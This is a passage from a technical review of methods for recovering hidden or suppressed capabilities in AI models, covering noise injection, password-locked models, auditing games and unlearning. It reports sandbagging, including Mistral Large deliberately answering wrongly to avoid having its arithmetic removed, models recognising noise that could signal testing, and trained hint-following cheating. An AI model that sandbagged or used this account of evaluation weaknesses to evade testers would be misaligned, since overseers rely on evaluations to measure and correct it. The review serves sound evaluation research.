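Rusanovsky and colleagues then searched for several starts for the same picture, beginning each search from a different unrelated photograph. They tested five pictures per concept and found at least ten starts for each picture. In one example, the new starts lay about 152 units from the original, while two random starts would typically be 181 apart, so the new ones were far from near-copies. The reconstructions were somewhat worse, at about 23 decibels for churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues take the number of possible starts as a sign that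 full erasure may be intractable. It certainly makes blocking starts one by one hopeless, but we can't infer from ten successful searches how often a random draw would succeed.

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) uses similar inversion to bring back unlearned concepts, also starting from an image that shows the concept. Shi and colleagues call a third inversion method an "oracle" because it needs the exact picture it is supposed to recover. Choosing the starting noise at random and counting how often the concept appears is more useful for estimating what users will see.

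### Supplying the concept inside the network

In their main experiment, Shi and colleagues change the erased model's internal signals rather than its noise. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal signals as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They train these on the original model only, and find features that respond to cats by comparing its signals for pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". They then select the features that respond more weakly in the erased model, and add the original model's missing response to the erased model's signals at every denoising step. The weights, prompt and starting noise stay the same.

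They began with 78 combinations of 13 concepts and six erasure methods. They excluded 11 that had too few usable cases, mostly because the erased model still drew the concept. For the other 67, they compared the chosen features with random features given the same values. They also tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. With the better rule, intervening on the chosen features produced the concept in 40% of test cases on average, compared with 2% for random features.

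Of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, 26 came back under at least one of the two rules, compared with only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. Features that still responded to the concept after erasure recovered only 4% on average under the rule the researchers tested them with. The effect therefore depends on restoring the signals that erasure had weakened.

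This shows that the rest of the erased network can still turn those signals into a picture. It is weaker evidence that the erased model still holds the concept, because the added signals come from the original model. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers added the cat signals while asking for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without them and 3 of 40 with random features instead. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much information about a concept survives erasure.

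Some of the recovered images are also less convincing than their scores. With the better rule, bicycle frames filled the whole picture, and the person requested in the prompt appeared in only 1% of images. Other images had cat fur but no cat. For cats after UCE, the success rate in the main results was up to 76%, but on fresh images, with the method fixed in advance, the detector accepted only 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 for random features. Human raters accepted a higher proportion, judging that 10 of 20 sampled intervention images showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

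## Adding noise to a model's weights or activations

A tester with access to a network can also add noise to its weights or activations (the internal signals it computes for each token). The altered model then answers as usual, often with greedy decoding. Most researchers who have tried this wanted to detect *sandbagging*, performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, whether on purpose or because of training. Noise has revived hidden skills in several models that researchers had instructed to fail. It has mostly not worked on models trained to hide a skill, even where another method showed that the skill was intact.

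### How this differs from sampling

Unlike raising the temperature, adding noise to a model's weights can change the order of the tokens' scores, and so change the greedy answer. Suppose the opening of a refusal scores 23 points higher than a suppressed opening, which gives the suppressed one about one chance in ten billion. If a particular draw of noise shifts that gap by 24 points in favour of the suppressed opening, it becomes the most probable one, and greedy decoding from the altered model produces it every time.

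One draw of noise also tends to affect many questions in the same way. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the noise is a matrix $N$ whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$, the output becomes

$$(W + N)x = Wx + Nx$$

The noise shifts the output by $Nx$, and each entry of this shift has standard deviation $\sigma \lVert x \rVert$. For two questions with inputs $x$ and $x'$, the correlation between the shifts is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $x'$. Questions with the same format and instructions usually produce similar activations, so noise that brings back the behaviour on one will often bring it back on many others. A noisy copy of the model is therefore closer to a single random draw for the whole test than to a separate draw for each question.

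A correct answer from a noisy copy can be good evidence of what the original weights encode, because random noise contains no chemistry or arithmetic. Textual inversion and guided samplers may supply some of what they find, whereas a noisy copy that solves hard problems has to be using something in the original weights. Guessing correctly, or selecting copies that happened to score well, can still make it look as if a behaviour was recovered when it wasn't. A correct answer from a noisy copy also doesn't show how often users of the original model would get it.

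### Which breaks first

The hope behind these tests is that suppression is a thin layer over a sturdier skill, so that noise breaks the suppression first. A simple model shows what this requires. At some noise level, let $S$ be the share of questions on which the suppression still works, and $K$ the share on which the skill still works. Accuracy is $a_0$ under suppression, $a_1$ with the skill, and $c$ for a guess:

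$$A = S\,a_0 + (1-S)\,\big[K a_1 + (1-K)\,c\big]$$

With $a_0$ = 5%, $a_1$ = 70% and four answer options:

| Suppression still works | Skill still works | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 90% | 35% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 90% | 10% | 7% |
| 0% | 0% | 25% |

Noise recovers the skill only at levels where $S$ has dropped and $K$ is still high. There may be no such levels. Training could spread the suppression over many layers, making it more robust to noise than the skill is. The skill could also be easy to disrupt, as with a long calculation, which has to survive the noise at every step rather than for the single letter of a multiple-choice answer. Or suppression could be the model's default state, so that restoring the skill takes a specific internal signal that random noise is unlikely to create.

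In the last row, the noise has destroyed everything and accuracy has still risen fivefold.

### Models built to hide a skill

The easiest way to make a model sandbag is to prompt it. Researchers put an instruction before each question, such as one telling the model to get about three quarters of its answers wrong. Prompted sandbagging is a rather weak stand-in for suppression by fine-tuning, because the weights don't change and removing the instruction restores the full score.

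In a *password-locked model*, the suppression is in the weights. The builder fine-tunes a capable model on examples that give a good answer when the prompt contains a set string, the password, and a bad answer when it doesn't. The bad answers can be wrong letters for multiple-choice tests, but for mathematics or programming they are often real attempts by a much weaker model, which the locked model learns to imitate. Anyone who knows the password can check that the skill is still there, which is rarely possible with other suppressed models.

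Some builders add circuit breaking, which trains the model's activations as well as its answers to differ when the password is missing. Others train models specifically to fool testers, as in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, which the next section covers.

### The noise sweep

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested both kinds. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated the sweep with five random seeds. They measured the improvement ratio, which is the best score of any noisy copy divided by the score without noise. For comparison, they ran the same sweep on each model with an ordinary prompt or with the password.

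Sandbagging models improved significantly in all 18 prompted combinations of model and test for which their table gives a significance test (their text counts 17). The average ratio was at most 1.14 for ordinary prompts and at least 1.18 for sandbagging prompts. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Ratio, ordinary prompt or password | Ratio, sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
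| Llama 3 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral 7B, school science (ARC) | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science (ARC) | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Locked DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Locked Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, 30 school mathematics problems | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral Large experiment is the most natural one because the prompt asked the model to do its best, not to fail. But the model also saw a note in which a developer wrote that a model scoring above 5% on arithmetic would not be deployed and would have its arithmetic knowledge removed. Without noise, Mistral Large solved 20 of the 30 problems, and in its reasoning it sometimes gave the threshold as a reason to answer wrongly. Two noisy copies solved all 30 and did not mention the note.

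Those two copies are unlikely to have solved every problem by luck. A copy with an independent two-thirds chance on each of the 30 problems would solve them all about once in 190,000 tries. But the suppression was extremely fragile. The model also returned to full performance when Tice and colleagues deleted the prompt's phrase about answers being monitored.

They then trained a small classifier to tell sandbagging from ordinary runs using only the improvement ratio. On models left out of its training, it was right 96.2% of the time, and a simpler linear classifier was right 86.7% of the time. They conclude that the jump in performance is distinctive enough that testers don't need a normal model for comparison.

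### How much of the improvement is skill

This conclusion depends on what the ratio measures. A full sweep produces about 500 noisy copies, and keeping the best score biases the result upwards. The bias is worst for models with low scores. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and every noisy copy answers them independently:

| Score without noise | What the noisy copies do | Expected best of 500 | Ratio |
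| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | Keep the same skill | 83% | 1.2 |
| 25% | Guess | 39% | 1.6 |
| 10% | Guess | 39% | 3.9 |
| 5% | Guess | 39% | 7.8 |

These figures are upper limits, because noisy copies give many of the same answers and strong noise can make a model incoherent. The ordinary models' ratios of 1.00 to 1.14 suggest that selection adds little when a model is confident. But a model that knows nothing about a subject would guess from the start, and its ratio could easily exceed 1.18, so the classifier might label it a sandbagger. The control this test most needs is a model that lacks the skill, and Tice and colleagues didn't include one.

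The last two rows are a problem for models told to answer wrongly. Tice and colleagues instructed the Phi-3 models to get the vast majority of questions wrong. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means it scored at most 9.7% without noise, well below chance. A rise from 9.7% to 100% would give this ratio, but so would a rise from 2.4% to 25%, which takes no knowledge of science. The tables in the appendix don't show how much the score rose, because none of them gives the models' test scores.

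Other results in the study are harder to explain by guessing. The mathematics problems have free-form numerical answers, and Llama 3 8B still improved by a factor of 1.80 on them. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues told the same model to get at most $x$% of science questions right. Its scores followed the instruction, up to its normal level of about 75%. Noise improved performance by more than 10% at every tested value of $x$ below 70. At the higher of these values, the model was already scoring far above chance, so random guessing would have lowered its score.

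A separate test avoids most of the selection bias. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, chose the noise level on 400 held-out questions and averaged five trials instead of keeping the best. They report accuracies for four models with sandbagging prompts:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | School science (ARC) |
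| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% → 56.5% | 30.3% → 49.0% | 17.8% → 74.7% |
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% → 33.0% | 24.8% → 33.1% | 16.5% → 45.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% → 40.7% | 14.5% → 24.7% | 6.5% → 30.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 45.9% | 48.8% → 42.4% | 47.5% → 53.3% |

Qwen3-32B clearly recovered real skill. Llama's score on hazardous knowledge rose by a factor of 1.7, from 14.5% to 24.7%, but the final score is almost exactly what random guessing would give. GPT-OSS-20B gained little or nothing.

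Llama's results also varied widely between trials. On school science, the mean was 30% and the standard deviation was 30 points. If the noise affected each question independently, trials on several hundred questions would differ by only two or three points. The spread is consistent with the noise affecting each copy's skill as a whole, restoring much of it in some copies and almost none in others. Keeping the best copy is therefore reasonable, as long as the tester chooses it on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half.

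Random damage can also fail to undo the suppression. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between tokens) whose links to related heads weakened under the sandbagging prompt. Switching off those heads in Qwen3-32B raised its MMLU score from 27.3% to 64.8%, while switching off randomly chosen heads left it at 27.1%.

### Noise in the activations

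Adding noise to activations instead of weights has given similar results. In 2025, researchers added random vectors to the activations at layer 7 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. When the prompt told the model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who always makes mistakes, the noise had a large effect on direct answers but helped only moderately when the model reasoned step by step.

In one of these experiments, the model saw a list of multiplication problems in which a small square marked the right option, then had to explain why it had chosen a marked answer. Its explanation usually didn't mention the mark, but adding noise made it do so more often. In a particularly good control, the square was missing from the prompt, and the model with noise never mentioned a mark, so the noise wasn't simply making it talk about marks.

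A password-locked model was much harder to recover. The test used 32 competition mathematics problems and a DeepSeek model that needed a password to solve them properly. Adding noise did not improve accuracy with greedy decoding. At temperature 1, the best of 100 random vectors improved accuracy slightly, but some of that gain may come from choosing the highest of 100 scores. Noise also didn't help when used to generate varied attempts for further training, where even rare correct solutions would have been useful.

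Vectors found by optimisation do better than random ones. A later search looked for vectors that strongly change a model's downstream activations. One of them raised a locked DeepSeek model's score on the same kind of problems from 3% to 23%. The search didn't use the correct answers to train the vector, so much of the skill was apparently still in the weights when random noise failed to reveal it.

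### Unlocking a model with one coordinate

The strongest evidence that noise can fail to reveal a skill a model still has comes from Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. The gap between locked and unlocked accuracy ranged from 77 to 98 percentage points, so all eleven models must have scored below chance without the password.

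To unlock a model, Le and colleagues first recorded its activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation $h$ along this direction is a single number, $h \cdot v$. They then replaced that number with its average unlocked value, $t^*$, and left the rest of the activation alone:

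$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

They did this at five layers, chosen to make the locked model's answers match the unlocked model's on training questions, and measured the result on other questions. The table gives the share of the gap that each method recovered in six of the models:

| Model | Gap | Noise | Coordinate set to zero | Coordinate set to unlocked value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
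| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 points | 1% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 points | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 points | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 points | 3% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 points | 1% | 68% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 points | 0% | 101% | 100% |

Across all eleven models, setting the coordinate to its unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and adding noise recovered at most 3%. The same edit along a random direction recovered at most 1%.

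The restored signal comes from outside the suppressed run, as in Shi and colleagues' interventions on image models. But here the signal is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers, and the knowledge must still be in the locked model. The method requires examples of the model behaving honestly, although two to five pairs of activations were enough.

### Why a random push rarely opens the lock

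Le and colleagues gradually moved the coordinate in Qwen2.5-1.5B from its locked value of −28 to its unlocked value of +68 to see when the skill returned. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way (at about +31), and then levelled off. Setting the coordinate to zero covers only 29% of the distance, which is short of that threshold and explains why it recovers so little in this model.

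Reaching the threshold from −28 takes a push of about 59 units in one particular direction. The model's activations at each layer consist of 1,536 numbers. If noise adds an independent random amount to each number, only a tiny part of the total push points the right way:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of crossing the threshold | Total length of the push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 420 million | 390 |
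| 20 | 1 in 590 | 780 |
| 40 | 1 in 14 | 1,570 |

At a standard deviation of 20, the total shift is 13 times as long as the useful shift, and nearly all of it goes in other directions, where it may damage the skill. Smaller noise does little good, because accuracy barely changes below the threshold. This calculation covers only one layer, whereas weight noise acts on every layer, and its effects can add up or cancel.

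Prompted sandbagging seems to work differently. Le and colleagues found that the honest value of the coordinate was close to zero in this case, so erasing it undid most of the sandbagging in Llama-3-8B. A prompted model has to read an instruction and carry it out, and if something disrupts that process, the model goes back to answering normally. A locked model stays locked unless it recognises the password, so disrupting that recognition can't unlock it. This difference could explain why noise works so much better on prompted models.

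The position of the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Setting the coordinate to zero was enough to unlock Gemma-2-27B and Qwen2.5-3B, yet noise recovered almost nothing in those models either. Random noise adds to the coordinate rather than erasing it, so an unlikely noise sample may still have been needed to move it far enough. Le and colleagues measured the full threshold curve in only one model, so the others may behave differently.

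The more precise edit, setting the coordinate, also fails to undo some suppression. When Le and colleagues added circuit breaking to a locked model, this edit recovered none of the gap. The model still performed almost normally with the password, so the skill had survived. The researchers think the altered network keeps redirecting its signals at later layers, which undoes any fixed correction made earlier.

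### Why the results on locked models disagree

Tice and colleagues report ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 for their two locked models, while Le and colleagues report practically zero recovery for eleven. The results may disagree partly because they are reported differently. The locked DeepSeek model had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, a small model that can solve very few mathematics problems, so a ratio of 5.0 could mean a rise from 2% to 10%. That would be a real improvement but would leave most of the skill hidden. The ratio is also uncertain, with a standard error of 1.7. For the locked Mistral model, a ratio of 3.1 could mean a rise from 8% to 25%, from about 32% to 100%, or anything in between.

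Niyigaba and colleagues tested noise on two similar Mistral models, also locked on hazardous knowledge. Average accuracy with noise was 15.6% and 15.5%, below chance. When they instead started the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct option, accuracy was 57.0% and 50.3%. Changing only the start of the answer thus got past the lock, as in the door code example, but adding noise didn't. However, they say they tuned every method on general-knowledge questions. If they did so here too, they may have chosen too little noise for a lock on hazardous knowledge.

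Too little noise could also explain some of the failures in Le and colleagues' experiment. They scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, so a model destroyed by noise would get about 25% right by chance. For Qwen2.5-32B, that score would count as recovering nearly a quarter of the gap. Noise recovered none of it, which suggests that the noise was too weak to disrupt the lock. The paper doesn't state the noise level or the number of random draws.

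The number of draws matters because of the threshold. If one draw in 590 crosses it, an average over a few draws will show no effect, while the best of 500 is more likely than not to cross it. Tice and colleagues found that the best score kept rising as they increased the number of noise draws to 100, including for the locked DeepSeek model. Some of that rise is selection bias, but some could come from rare draws that unlock the model.

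Tice and colleagues also used a different shape of noise for the locked models. They added it through low-rank adapters, small pairs of matrices whose product is added to the weights, instead of changing each weight independently. With rank 8, the noise in each layer can shift the activations in only eight directions, so the shift in each direction is larger than if the same total were spread over thousands. This probably makes the results vary more from draw to draw, which favours a method that keeps the best one.

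The simplest way to settle the disagreement would be to run both noise methods on both sets of locked models, report accuracies, and retest the best copies on new questions. The evidence so far suggests that random noise occasionally recovers part of a locked skill but seldom most of it. An improvement well above chance on new questions is strong evidence of a hidden skill, but results from the eleven locked models show that a lack of improvement is very weak evidence against one.

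### Models that recognise the noise

A model that sandbags strategically might detect the noise and treat it as a sign of testing. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed eight models two sentences, added noise to the activations for one of the sentences, and asked which one had been perturbed. Every model reached an accuracy of around 80% or more at some noise level, and most reached 100%.

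Fornasiere and colleagues also asked the models other questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% over a range of noise levels at which the models could also find the noise, so they weren't just picking the noisy sentence whatever the question. Olmo, a model whose training checkpoints are public, could already find the noise after pretraining.

Fornasiere and colleagues also showed models a single sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. On unperturbed sentences, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise levels in the usable range, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time, though Olmo rarely did. Two Qwen models could to some extent distinguish Gaussian noise from dropout, a training technique that sets random parts of the signal to zero. The researchers worry that a model able to detect dropout could use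 it to tell training from deployment and behave differently in each.

The finding means that evaluators running noise tests can't assume the model has no way of knowing a test is under way. A model that is sandbagging strategically could in principle respond to noise by continuing to fail, or by failing more carefully, but none of these experiments tested that. The models answered direct questions about noise, which doesn't show that they would notice it unprompted or change their behaviour because of it.

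The noise was also easier to detect than it would be in a weight-noise test, because it affected only one sentence and the model processed the question and its answer normally. Weight noise disturbs all of the model's processing, including whatever part of the network would detect the noise, and leaves no clean sentence to compare with. Even a model that recognised weight noise could keep sandbagging only if its sandbagging mechanism still worked.

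Recognition also doesn't explain why noise failed to unlock password-locked models. Those models learned to give bad answers whenever the password is missing, and nothing in their training taught them to treat noise as a signal. They stayed locked because random noise didn't supply what the password normally does.

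## How sampling compares with fine-tuning as a test

Adding noise failed to bring back skills that locked models still had, so a random search can evidently miss a great deal. The usual stronger test is fine-tuning, in which a tester trains the model briefly, often on a few examples of the missing behaviour, and checks whether the behaviour returns. Fine-tuning generally finds far more than sampling, but it also changes the model, so a success may mean that the tester taught the behaviour.

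### What each kind of access can show

Tests differ in how much of the system the tester can reach:

| Access | Typical test | What a success shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Repeating or rephrasing a question | Users can get the behaviour from the deployed model |
| Decoding settings | Higher temperature, no cutoff | The behaviour is within reach of a changed sampler, if a control does worse |
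| Activations | Noise, or setting one coordinate | The rest of the network can still produce the behaviour |
| Weights | Noise, or fine-tuning | A small change to the model brings the behaviour back |

Nobody can try every prompt, so the worst output that a prompt search finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could give. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how loose that bound can be. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. They then tried five ways of finding a prompt that restored the knowledge, and six ways of tampering with activations or weights. These are some of the accuracies on four-option questions, where guessing gives 0.25:

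| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Circuit breaking had removed 44 points of accuracy. The best prompt recovered 2 of them, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo leading methods in 16 training steps. TAR, which aims to resist later tampering, held up best, but it left the model barely able to write fluently.

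Che and colleagues searched for prompts and didn't draw repeated answers, so their table doesn't show what sampling would have found. The closest comparison with a random method comes from Le and colleagues' tests on the eleven locked models from the last section. Fine-tuning recovered about as much as setting the coordinate did, while weight noise recovered almost nothing. In image models, textual inversion did much better than the noise probe on some erased models but worse on others.

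### Why training costs so much less than searching

A short calculation shows why fine-tuning can succeed where sampling is hopeless. Take two outcomes, a refusal and a suppressed behaviour with probability $p$, and train on a demonstration of the behaviour. In the idealised setting used earlier for suppression, the log-odds of the behaviour rise at a rate of $2(1-p)$. While $p$ is small, that rate is nearly constant, so the training time needed to reach even odds grows with the logarithm of $1/p$. The number of draws needed to see the behaviour grows with $1/p$ itself:

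| Starting probability | Average draws to see it once | Training time to even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 units |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 6 units |
| 1 in $10^{10}$ | 10 billion | 12 units |
| 1 in $10^{15}$ | a million billion | 18 units |

Real networks are more complicated, but the contrast is so large that the details hardly matter. The tester does need a demonstration of the behaviour, and without one has to reward the behaviour whenever the model happens to produce it. The log-odds then rise at only $2p(1-p)$, so progress at first is about as slow as searching by random sampling.

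### Unlocking password-locked models

Experiments on password-locked models support both points. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models to test elicitation methods on skills the models were known to have. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions, then fine-tuned them without the password.

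For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because one letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one part of the mathematics set also restored performance on the other parts, often even when each part had its own password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their unlocked level. Adding more answers from Llama 7B didn't close the gap.

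Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models without demonstrations, using only a way to check answers. In one method, the model attempts 640 problems, trains on the 64 best answers, and repeats this 50 times. This method recovered most of the programming skill. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia 1B, because almost none of the model's answers earned a reward.

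The whole run produces 32,000 answers. If the locked model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and doesn't improve, the run contains about three correct answers. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, there is a 97% chance that the run contains none.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on models with circuit breaking. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could both reveal hidden skills, while steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations) failed. Only fine-tuning worked for programming.

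Le and colleagues dispute the conclusion about steering, at least for multiple-choice questions. When they set the coordinate to its unlocked value in models the earlier study released, they recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two Mistral models and 44% in Gemma-2-9B. They accept that fine-tuning works and still call it the most reliable method that changes weights.

### An audit with unknown models

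In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden behaviours. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) withheld that information from the testers. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other had to identify those two models and the tasks on which they underperformed.

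The auditors first worked for 160 person-hours without training the models and classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 that coin flips would give.

The auditors' main training test used one example. They picked a problem the model had struggled with, trained the model for many passes on a stronger model's correct solution, and kept the version that scored best. On Cedar, which sandbagged on many tasks, this always raised the score above the score the password unlocked. The auditors then identified Cedar with confidence.

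The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security challenges, and the auditors ran out of time before they could train on those. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one demonstration from these challenges, and its score rose by 35 points. In that sense, one demonstration was enough to fully elicit each sandbagging model.

Fine-tuning also improved honest models. A single demonstration raised the score of a benign model called Baobab by 10 points on graduate science questions, and the auditors continued to suspect it. A small reference model that they knew to be honest gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants each model's best score can fine-tune every model without knowing why a score rose.

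The gains from training did not always transfer to other tasks. Training Cedar on one science solution raised its score on the security challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks had almost no effect on its score on the task it sandbagged. Training the models to comply with harmful requests didn't help either, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had unlocked models that way, often with training data much closer to the test.

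#### The noise tests

After the game, the researchers tried weight noise on Cedar and Oak, adapting Tice and colleagues' method by adding the noise through low-rank adapters. They again divided the best score with noise by the score without it. This ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. At those averages, a model that scores 40% without noise would reach about 44% if it was sandbagging and about 42% if it wasn't.

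The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but the two groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. Cedar often improved under noise even with its password, when it was not sandbagging. Models that had only been prompted to underperform typically had a ratio of about 2, which fits the earlier evidence that prompted sandbagging is much more fragile.

The researchers already knew which models were sandbagging when they ran these tests, and they warn that such success is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won with the same method. Even with that advantage, adding noise didn't reliably distinguish a sandbagging model from an honest one that had room to improve. It also required many runs at different noise levels and seeds, which takes a lot of compute when each task is a long sequence of actions.

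### Teaching or revealing

A skill that appears after fine-tuning may be new, because models acquire skills through training. In the auditing game, for example, one task was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always plays the same moves. After training on one successful game, most models, including honest ones, scored close to 100% because they could replay that game.

Oak's result on the security challenges is less clear. Its password raises its score by only 13 points, but one demonstration raised it by 35. At least 22 of those 35 points must have come from something other than undoing the lock, such as learning the format or how to use the tools.

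One reply is that a few solved problems don't show how to solve thousands of different ones, so a model that can suddenly solve them after training on those few must already have had most of the skill. The strength of this argument depends on how varied the task is. It is persuasive for programming but plainly wrong for noughts and crosses. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that, on two of their four tasks, training a locked model on the weak model's own answers made the locked model slightly more accurate. Those answers are unlikely to have taught it to do better, so the training probably restored some of the ability it had been trained to hide.

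#### Testing on facts that the training didn't contain

Facts allow a cleaner test than skills. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when a treaty was signed doesn't help the model guess when an unrelated bridge opened, so correct answers on the remaining fifth must come from information still in the weights after unlearning.

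Their definition of removal is strict. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact only if the two share no information:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Information about a fact has been removed from the weights if a different true answer would not have made the final weights predictably different. When a model is retrained on some of the facts, high accuracy on the rest proves that information survived, but low accuracy doesn't prove that none did.

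For knowledge from pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true for all three unlearning methods, at settings that did little damage to other knowledge. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For example, if the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%. Measured from the 25% expected from guessing, the recovery would be only 81%.

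The experiment also includes a control that most of the others lack. Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to made-up people and ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen them. Its best accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining was 31.2%. Chance is 25%, and choosing the best of several training settings could explain much of the difference. Retraining alone therefore doesn't produce correct answers.

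Recovery was much weaker when a model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy, which could be little more than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to remove. The facts about TOFU's fictional authors used in the sampling experiments were also learned through fine-tuning, so leak rates on TOFU may understate how much pretrained knowledge survives the same unlearning methods.

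They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts after unlearning. They trained birthdays into the first half of the layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test could still fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others.

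### Behaviours that return after unrelated training

Training on unrelated data can't teach a model the behaviour. Yet Doshi and Stickland (*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, 2024) report that such training almost completely restored the performance that two unlearning methods had removed, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still in the weights. They also raised accuracy more than tenfold by rephrasing questions or giving five examples in the prompt. As with the largest noise ratios, part of that increase could come from the model guessing again.

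Customers often fine-tune a model further for their own purposes, so developers have a practical reason to care whether suppression survives further fine-tuning. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared suppression methods on this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They then suppressed the cheating with several methods, including supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and their own method, PEARL. PEARL starts some training answers partway through a cheating answer, so that the model learns to recover after it has started cheating as well as to avoid starting.

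The table shows how often a hint turned a correct answer into the wrong one it pointed to. The last two columns are separate experiments:

| Suppression method | Right after suppression | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Fine-tuning on unrelated examples, which were worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, roughly doubled the cheating rate for every suppression method. Even after this increase, the model suppressed with PEARL cheated less often than the models suppressed with the other two methods had before the fine-tuning. A customer could therefore unintentionally double the cheating rate that a developer had measured before release.

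But the cheating came back only in part. Its rate was 70.3% before suppression, and the original model, which nobody had taught to cheat, followed hints 26.1% of the time. The counts are also small. He and colleagues took one greedy answer per question and counted only questions that the model got right without a hint, so cheating rose after supervised fine-tuning from about seven questions to about twelve in each of three runs. They don't report how the same unrelated examples affect the original model. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, cheating after supervised fine-tuning rose only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

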